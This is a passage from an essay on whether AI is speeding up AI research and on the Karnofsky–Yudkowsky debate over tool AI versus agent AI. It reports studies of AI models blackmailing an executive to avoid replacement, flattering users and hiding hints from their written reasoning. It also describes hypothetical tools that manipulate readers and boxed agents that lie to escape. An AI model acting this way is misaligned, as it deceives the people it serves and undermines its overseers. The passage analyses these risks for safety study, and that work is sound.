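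The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index also began to climb about twice as fast, but in mid-to-late 2024. That was when reasoning models appeared, which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores show no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In that case, its pace doubled once, for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

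The timing fits this explanation well. METR had evidence that it thought pointed to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how well those reasons address nostalgebraist's argument.

Computing power could be another cause. METR was confident that Anthropic's training runs had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's formula, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both quadruple, progress is four times as fast, but quadrupling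 labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for how many chips its researchers used would be a better test. If the company bought chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to try, some of the results from those chips are also due to AI. Separating the effect of more chips from the effect of AI's help still matters in practice, because a government could limit the supply of chips for experiments more easily than the help AI gives researchers.

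Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If software had supplied half of it and training runs grew no faster than before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for other assumptions. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of experiments is limited, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in software progress, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that AI may now be making researchers about ten times as fast.

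That is close to the result of informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, where staff voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation is no stronger as evidence, because it assumes that AI caused the doubling. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, or Tadepalli is right about chips, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough to explain the doubling.

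AI still mainly helps people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### Anthropic's own data

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time of the report.

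The fourfold productivity gain that the economists thought too high also comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee work without AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

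Anthropic also tests its models directly, so these results don't depend on staff's estimates of their own productivity. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

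This is a large gain on work that AI companies do, but the test has a fixed goal and an exact score. It also starts from code with plenty of room for improvement. A company's main training code may have much less, because expert engineers have already spent years improving it, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Claude could cut the cost of the next large training run 52-fold.

Claude had more freedom in another project, where several copies proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The copies of Claude closed 97% in 800 hours of combined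 work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method, which scored well on small models, did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The project shows that AI can carry out a long series of experiments when people have defined success, which is a substantial part of research but leaves out choosing what to study.

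Anthropic also tried to measure some of that judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

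As Anthropic acknowledges, these scores are not a fair comparison between Claude and people, because it deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor. A model could win most of these comparisons and still have worse judgement over a whole day's work. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though it depends on Claude fairly judging suggestions from other versions of Claude. The researcher also had no second chance to choose.

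### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The figure for code is the easiest of these to misread. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR, worked out what it would mean for research. Suppose that research output depends on the amount of code, *q*, and the amount of all other work, *w*, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

Y = q^β × w^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code leads to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If β was one quarter, the same formula gives about 1.7 times as much.

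Kwa shows that the rise in research output from eight times as much code barely depends on how easily more code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers would shift their time away from coding to whatever was holding them up. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and research output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute (σ = 3), they would spend nearly all their time coding. Each hour would need to be only 4.2 times as productive, and research output would rise 3.07-fold.

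Kwa then considers why the gain might be smaller. AI may speed up routine code much more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the data were sparse. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research is about twofold. Engineers may also write programs they would not have bothered with otherwise, because writing them is now easy or fun. Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding tools make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the model and the conclusion.

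Anthropic's research as a whole would still speed up by less than 2.5 times, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Using the formula that Tadepalli later applied, Kwa calculates that making each researcher 2.83 times as productive would make research as a whole about 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's answer is nearer ten because she asks what would double the rate at which models improve, and some of that improvement comes from larger training runs. She also allows for ideas getting harder to find, which raises her figure further.

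| What increased at Anthropic in 2026 | Size of increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Output per researcher, staff survey in March | 4 times | People judge their own productivity |
| Speed at own work, chat polls in October | 12 times | Informal votes by emoji |
| Output per researcher, Kwa's estimate | About 2.5 times | Assumes that coding took half of researchers' time |
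| Pace of model improvement, METR's estimate | About 2 times | Covers only well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence is secret |

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 provides the best reason to distrust the surveys. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

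The first trial tested old tools on a small group of developers working on software they knew well. METR (2026) therefore began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took either group.

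METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder. The second trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it is weak evidence that the effect is small. The first trial still gives good reason to distrust self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

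In a later survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The workers estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group. In the spring of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. These estimates are well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, but they rise over time.

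Companies have used such surveys to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited one as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the survey almost worthless as support for it, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's other objection, which matters more for an intelligence explosion, was that the report concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then.

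### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other companies have reported different results from Anthropic's. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

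If both companies' figures are right, having AI write most of the code is not enough to make models improve faster. Google DeepMind may use AI less effectively than Anthropic does, or something other than AI may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. But Google DeepMind's position has become less clear. In late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His interview remark is weaker evidence than an internal index, though it may reflect newer models.

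On 22 November, OpenAI published the record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between loss and the size of training runs would have implied a slowdown.

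A sevenfold change is much larger than any change in the test scores, and it suggests that the acceleration is not limited to Anthropic. Loss also doesn't depend on which test questions someone chose. But it has no fixed relationship to the work a model can do, so the change doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. The curve alone also can't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from human discoveries, better data or more computing power.

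### How to recognise an explosion in the data

On the economists' estimate, each doubling of training efficiency adds about the same number of points to Anthropic's index, so a straight line represents steady exponential growth. dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, and dividing this by 1.9 gives about 15 a year before October 2025. The published data therefore show a change from one steady rate to a faster one. In an explosion, by contrast, each gain would lead to a larger one and the line would keep getting steeper, perhaps rising 29 points in one year, 45 in the next and 70 in the year after.

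Scores would start rising faster both at the start of an explosion and after a lucky discovery, so the next few years of scores should be more informative than the last one. If the rate falls back towards 15 points a year, the acceleration probably came from a one-time gain, or ideas became harder to find faster than AI's help increased. A rate that stays near 29 is harder to interpret. Cotra points out that easy ideas run out sooner at that pace, so AI's help would have to keep increasing just to maintain it. A steady 29 points a year, with no extra growth in computing power, would put the loop near the borderline between fading and accelerating.

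Test scores may soon be too imprecise to track progress. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the tests in the index, which could make progress appear to slow down when it has not. METR has had the same problem measuring how long a task AI can complete. Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's existing tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

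Researchers could measure the loop more directly by giving the same research problems to teams working with each new model and to teams working without AI. They could then see how much each point on the index adds to research effort, which the economists could only estimate from surveys, and whether that gain is increasing. METR has suggested short, intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for long enough to make the comparison.

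Records of how many chips a company uses for experiments would help to separate AI's contribution from the cause Tadepalli proposes. The dates when the company's staff get each new model would show whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter. AI companies already have much of this information. The material that METR saw at Anthropic but could not describe included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

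## What a tool AI is, and whether it would be safe

Karnofsky's second objection to the institute concerned whether advanced AI has to act for itself. He proposed tool AI, which sounds simple when described in English, but Yudkowsky thought it would be much harder to write as a safe program.

### Karnofsky's definition

Karnofsky defined both kinds of system as programs with two steps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reprinted this part of his critique for discussion, gives his wording. The first step is the same for a tool and an agent: "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." The second step differs:

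- A tool summarises the calculation in a form the user can follow. It shows what action A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high value of P.
- An agent carries out action A.

His main example was Google Maps. For a driver in a hurry, P might be a score for short travel time, D the program's maps and traffic data, and A a particular route. The program scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and ask again. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, acted as an agent because it spoke its answers. It could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

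A tool AI first works out what would make P high, then describes the result. Neither step is an instruction to make P high, so Karnofsky thought it was a "category error" to say that such a program wants anything. He also saw no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive. A tool could still misread a question and rank a bad option first, much as a route planner might send a driver to the wrong Newcastle, but it would have no motive to hide the mistake.

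The argument works only if programmers can separate calculating from acting. Karnofsky believed they could in nearly all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He accepted that some routes to AGI, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding it, might not allow this separation. But he thought most of those routes would also rule out the institute's plan, because nobody could install a carefully designed utility function in a system they did not understand.

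Karnofsky also hoped that a tool-AGI would help solve the safety problem. People could examine its reasoning and ask it what an agent with a proposed utility function would do, before anyone built that agent. If the tool did this well enough, it would make all earlier work on Friendly AI unnecessary. However, people would be relying on the tool's answers about matters they could not yet judge for themselves, so the plan works only if he is right that a tool has no reason to mislead them.

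### Tools, oracles and agents in boxes

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and with AI that acts on its own goals. It examines how dangerous an oracle would be and how much it would help to "box" the AI, or confine it so that it can affect the world only through its answers. Oracles that are superhuman in a narrow area already exist. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as an example.

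The word "oracle" describes what a system does, and Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool without goals or an agent that may only answer. Karnofsky complained that the institute's writers had considered only agents. He distinguished three designs that might look identical to a user typing in questions:

| Design | Its goal | Why it only answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | None | Its program contains no instruction to do anything else |
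| Oracle with a goal | To answer well | Its designers chose that goal |
| Boxed agent | Anything, perhaps something harmful | People have cut off its other means of acting |

A boxed agent might lie to persuade someone to release it. An oracle whose goal was to be right might arrange events to match its predictions. A tool, as Karnofsky defined it, would have no reason to do either.

Karnofsky found that the writings people recommended to him assumed that an AGI would have goals, which was the point in dispute. Stephen Omohundro, for example, defined an artificial intelligence in a 2008 paper as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world. Such a definition cannot show that every AGI will have goals. The closest thing to an argument Karnofsky could find was an older essay in which Yudkowsky said that even an AI built to answer questions needs goals to decide how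 to think, including which facts to look for and which of countless possible answers to consider. Karnofsky thought this was vague and pointed out that ordinary software already runs powerful searches as a tool. A chess program decides which positions to examine without having any goal outside the game.

### Where five systems fall

A route planner is a tool because the driver can ignore it. But if a million drivers follow its advice, the advice changes the traffic the program predicts. If the developers start rewarding the program for predicting journey times accurately, it might learn to send people down roads where traffic is easy to predict, even if other roads are faster. It could learn this without anyone telling it to influence drivers, because doing so would raise its score.

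A chess engine is a tool when it shows a player the best move and an agent when it plays online by itself. Deep Blue was also an agent when it played Kasparov, even though an IBM employee moved the pieces, because the employee had no say in the moves. When a person carries out a program's advice, the program is a tool only if that person is free to refuse the advice and understands it well enough to know when to refuse.

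A self-driving car is an agent because it steers and brakes without a person's approval. Its route planner would be a tool if it displayed routes on a screen instead of directing the steering.

A language model answering a question leaves the decision to the user, as a tool does, but it otherwise fits Karnofsky's definition badly. It produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. It has no list of actions, no parameter P that a programmer could inspect, and no point at which it stops calculating and starts reporting.

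The same model becomes part of an agent when someone runs it in a loop with access to a computer. A short program runs each piece of text the model produces as a command, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next command. This is the "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky, and it requires no change to the model. Some systems fall between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky would have let a tool take a few simple actions that people had chosen in advance, such as fetching data from Google, but required it to get permission for anything else. By that standard, a model that looks up web pages before answering may still be a tool.

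These cases show that Karnofsky's safety argument holds only if a person decides whether to act and no part of the system selects its reports for their effect on that person. A language model that only answers questions meets the first condition. Yudkowsky's reply is mostly about the second.

### The four hard parts of a planning tool

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released with *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky had sketched his Google Maps AGI as a short program. In simplified form, it runs:

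```
goal = understand(request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    remember the action with the highest score
report(best action)
```

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to do anything that people and computers could not already do. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky counted four parts of the program that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding the request, predicting outcomes, searching for plans and explaining the result.

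People leave out most of what they want when they make a request. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines asking a superintelligent AI to prevent human suffering. Its first suggestions might be ways to kill everyone, using plagues, nuclear weapons or tiny robots, followed by several ways to lobotomise everyone. An agent would carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would show the list, so people could see that it had misunderstood them, correct it and ask again. The tool is clearly safer here, as long as people can tell what each plan would do.

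Karnofsky expected people to discover how the human brain makes predictions and to run the same method on better hardware. A person can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so he thought a computer could too. Tallinn suspected that all the problems were hidden in the prediction function. He asked what would happen if someone gave the system an extremely hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would guarantee that trying to answer it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that the program would work only with the data and hardware it had, and that nothing in it could try to get more.

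A commenter on Karnofsky's objection raised a subtler difficulty. The function could predict either what would happen if people carried out a plan or what would happen if the program displayed it. Suppose the plan is to evacuate a city. Carrying it out might save lives, while displaying it might start a panic. If the program predicts the effects of displaying a plan, it will favour plans for their effect on the reader.

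**Searching for plans.** No computer could examine every possible action. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show that finding a good plan can be hard even when predicting its result is easy. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop a computer method that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new programs. Yudkowsky inferred that a tool able to find better plans than humanity would have to do original research and write its own code. The plan it chose would depend on the user's goal and on which plans its methods could easily find.

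**Explaining the result.** If a player asked Deep Blue why it had recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. Similarly, a tool AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no person could work out whether the protein would fold as the tool predicted. One answer is that people can check the result without following the reasoning, by making the protein and testing it on cells. But tests are less help with a plan that people can try only once, such as a change to the world economy.

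Karnofsky made the argument more exact by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He proposed a program that would work out AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would revise the program until the plan looked safe, carry out the plan by other means, and allow more automation only after many successes. He argued this would be better than trying to prove an AGI safe before anyone had one to experiment with.

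Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register. Nobody could tell how it represented the world, so nobody could give it a goal outside its sensors or translate its plans. Even with a more readable design, people who ask about a plan's effects want to know about the effects they care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A tool that did not know music was valuable might describe both plans the same way, and a tool that listed every effect would never finish.

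Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also uses limited inputs and does calculations that no driver could read, yet its map makes the result clear. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful comparison. He cited the system that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would have been almost impossible to explain any of its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film. Yudkowsky hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable, and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

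Language models have made part of this problem easier. They have learned from ordinary writing that people value music collections, and they can explain a plan in plain language and answer follow-up questions. It is less clear whether their explanations are true. In a study reported in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

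### The patient who is told that death is certain

Designers might tell the tool to choose plans that people can understand, so that they don't have to take its plans on faith. Yudkowsky argued that other things would then go wrong, and he adapted an example from a commenter called Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that there is no cure and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

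The answer gets a high score because the program has scored its report by what happens after someone reads it. In an example with invented figures, a painful treatment cures 90% of the patients who take it. Only 60% of patients agree to it if they know about the pain, but everyone agrees if they believe it is painless. Of the patients told they will die soon, 99% lose hope and die soon.

| Report | Chance that it is true | Chance that the patient recovers |
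|---|---|---|
| "The treatment should cure you, but it is painful" | 90% | 54% |
| "You will die soon" | 99% | 1% |
| "The treatment should cure you, and it is painless" | 0% | 90% |

A tool that scores its reports by accuracy will predict that the patient dies, because that prediction is self-fulfilling. If it scores them by whether the patient recovers, it will lie about the pain. An honest report scores lower in both cases. Yudkowsky added that a tool that scored reports by the patient's happiness would have a reason to talk the patient into taking drugs.

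Multiplying the two scores would rank the honest report above the other two in the table. But a report that mentioned the cure and left out the pain would score even higher. It would be true 90% of the time and lead to recovery 90% of the time, without containing any false statements. Each fix to the scoring rule removes one kind of manipulation but may leave another.

Karnofsky's program, as he wrote it, would not make this mistake, because it scores actions, not reports. Taking the treatment leads to a better outcome than despair, so the program would rank the treatment first, and a fixed procedure would then describe it. One commenter on Armstrong's post said that a tool only tries to report correctly which plans would maximise P, not to produce output that maximises P itself. A plan that would work well still ranks first even if it sounds horrible, so making it sound attractive would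 not raise its score.

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, though not impossible, to explain a superhuman plan with a fixed procedure. When people write or talk, they consider how others will understand them, and he expected that an AI with an alien way of planning would have to do the same. The patient example therefore shows only that a tool risks manipulating its user if its designers let it choose its words for their effect, which they may be tempted to do to get explanations people can follow.

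Armstrong thought nearly the whole problem lay in the summary. If the designers tell the AI to write summaries that people will later agree were good, a plan to alter people's minds until they agree would satisfy the rule. People also cannot pick out good summaries by comparing several, because they do not know what happens in the plans. They could train the AI on small problems and make spot checks, which he considered better than nothing but weak protection when a plan affects everyone's future.

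### What language models have done

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. The text does not change in response to the model's predictions, so the model cannot get a better score by making them come true. This stage is close to Karnofsky's picture of a calculation on fixed data. In later stages, developers reward the model for answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highly. Armstrong had warned against scoring an AI's report by the reader's reaction, as this training does.

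In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The model told users what they wanted to hear because similar answers had earned higher ratings, not because anyone had instructed it to mislead them. This is much milder than the deliberate manipulation Yudkowsky feared, but it shows that a system can give misleading advice without any plan to deceive.

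A second result from 2025 fits less well with the comparison to Google Maps. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions about unrelated subjects, the trained model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, including some harmful advice, while the original model gave none. Karnofsky inferred how a program would behave from the steps its programmers had written. Nobody writes the steps a trained model follows, so the absence of an instruction to do harm is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

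Other experiments have tested what happens when someone puts a model in a loop. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of email accounts at imaginary companies. In one test, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of the runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in real use. But the test does show that a model people mostly use for answering questions can produce the plans of a misaligned agent when someone connects it to an email account.

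A defender of tool AI can fairly reply that these models are not what Karnofsky described, since developers trained them to please people and often to complete tasks as agents. Different training might produce a more honest adviser, as designs such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI aim to do. The findings mainly weaken the assumption that a system is safe because it only produces text.

### Dangerous plans from a powerful search

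Bostrom's objection would apply even to a tool that reported its plans honestly. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of his book, he warned that a tool's internal search could discover dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour. A search returns whatever scores highest, and a more powerful search can go further beyond what its designers had in mind. A weak search for a way to end an epidemic might recommend vaccines and quarantine. A much stronger one might find a plan that works faster by causing a harm that the scoring rule doesn't count, and present it as a series of ordinary laboratory orders.

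The second danger is that the search itself may produce an agent. To solve a hard problem, a program may have to divide the work, run experiments and decide what to try next. If it finds that the best way to do this is to create a process that pursues a goal, the tool will contain an agent that the programmers never wrote. Bostrom therefore argued in *Superintelligence* that giving a superintelligence an openly agent-like structure could make it more predictable and transparent, since people would at least know where to look for its goal.

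One defence of tool AI is that a dangerous plan harms nobody until someone carries it out, and Karnofsky's procedure gives people repeated chances to reject a plan and revise the program. Armstrong agreed that this would stop some disasters. People carrying out a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude and so on would soon see what was happening and stop. But he thought this could make the remaining plans worse. If the AI takes into account that people may stop a plan halfway, the highest-scoring plans will be ones that people do not want to stop, or do not want to stop until it is too late. The AI would be searching for plans that seduce people, even though no one had asked it to.

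Whether this happens again depends on whether the program assumes that people will faithfully carry out every step. If it does, there is no reason for it to look for seductive plans. But its forecasts will be less realistic, because real people do stop halfway, so the safer version would be somewhat less useful. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the user's most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan would often put the AI in charge of carrying it out. The user could still refuse, but the suggestion would keep appearing near the top of the list.

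Many readers felt that Yudkowsky and Armstrong had addressed a more powerful system than the one Karnofsky proposed. One commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a tool much less powerful and more transparent than the superintelligence Armstrong described. Another pointed to spam filters, which sort far more email than any person could and use a method that engineers understand and can adjust. A third replied that most learning methods in use were harder to understand than the one in spam filters.

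The complaint is right about Google Maps, which finds good routes without doing original research or modelling the driver's feelings. It is a weaker defence of what Karnofsky said about AGI, because he told Tallinn that his system need not be narrow and might be able to design superweapons and cure every disease. Tallinn suggested that such a system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial skill, or really an oracle, which seemed safe because people pictured it working on narrow problems.

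There may be useful systems between these two. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed an AI that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, and that resets after each problem. It could be brilliant at mathematics but would have no information about people that it could use to manipulate them. Another commenter replied that such a system would be much more useful if it were given some physics, and could become very dangerous if it were given enough information about human beings. On this view, a tool's safety depends on what information its makers give it as well as on whether it acts. Today's general-purpose language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which puts them at the dangerous end of that range.

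### Over-trust and misuse

Another problem is that after a tool's first dozen recommendations have worked, people may approve the next one without checking it. Karnofsky's own plan allowed for something like this, since he expected people to let a tool collect data with less and less supervision once they had seen particular steps work as intended. Less supervision is sensible for simple, repeated tasks whose results people can check, but it is risky for a rare decision unlike any the tool has faced before, because a good record is then little evidence that the tool is right. People who approve everything are only carrying out the tool's decisions, like the IBM employee who moved Deep Blue's pieces.

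Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worked out exactly how much safety people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestions. The gain must depend on how well the person can judge them. An engineer who reviews a bridge design may catch a fatal error, but the same engineer could do little more than guess whether a new theory of physics is right.

People may also trust an adviser for the wrong reasons. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. They still made the decision themselves, as Karnofsky's definition requires, but the advice made them worse at judging the situation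 and more likely to seek the model's advice again.

Karnofsky had conceded to Tallinn that misuse was a danger. Honest answers would not prevent it, because accurate instructions for making a deadly virus are more dangerous than inaccurate ones. Tallinn added that even someone trying to take over the world might accidentally destroy it by asking an ambiguous question and following the answer. Karnofsky proposed checks and balances on whoever controlled the tool.

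AI companies now also train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. This goes beyond Karnofsky's definition, under which the tool calculates and the person makes every decision. To refuse well, a model has to predict what the user might do with an answer and judge whether that would be harmful. Google Maps doesn't have to do either to give a driver directions.

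## Whether tools would stay tools

A safe tool AI would reduce the danger only if people kept using it as a tool. Karnofsky expected this. In the part of his critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He reasoned from existing software, which usually ran as a tool and kept surpassing people in surprising new fields. His forecast covered both what engineers could build and what people would choose to build.

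Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would choose agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that the remedy was security measures to stop them, because anyone reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent for the sake of power would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky replied that most software already acted without human approval. A computer moves data around in its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without anyone signing off. Factory robots move their own arms, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice software that shows them information, so they overestimate how common it is. In his view, programmers leave the human out whenever human advice is more trouble than it is worth, which is most of the time.

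Most of his examples are small decisions that a program makes constantly and that engineers have tested thoroughly. They are weaker evidence about rare, important decisions, where taking a few minutes of someone's time matters little.

Commenters on Karnofsky's objection also expected agents. One listed driverless cars, autopilots and pacemakers, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another argued that people always build whatever they discover they can build. A third objected that nobody seemed to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to leave lasting radioactivity. But the second and third commenters agreed that agents were different, because they would need no vast industrial effort and promised enormous benefits.

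### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a fuller case against the forecast, arguing that agents would be worth more to their owners than tools and would also become more intelligent.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Suppose that human approval takes up a share *h* of the time, and that AI makes everything else *s* times as fast. The whole process speeds up by:

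1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As *s* grows, the term (1 − h)/s shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. If human approval takes half the total time, the process can at most double in speed, however fast the AI becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision.

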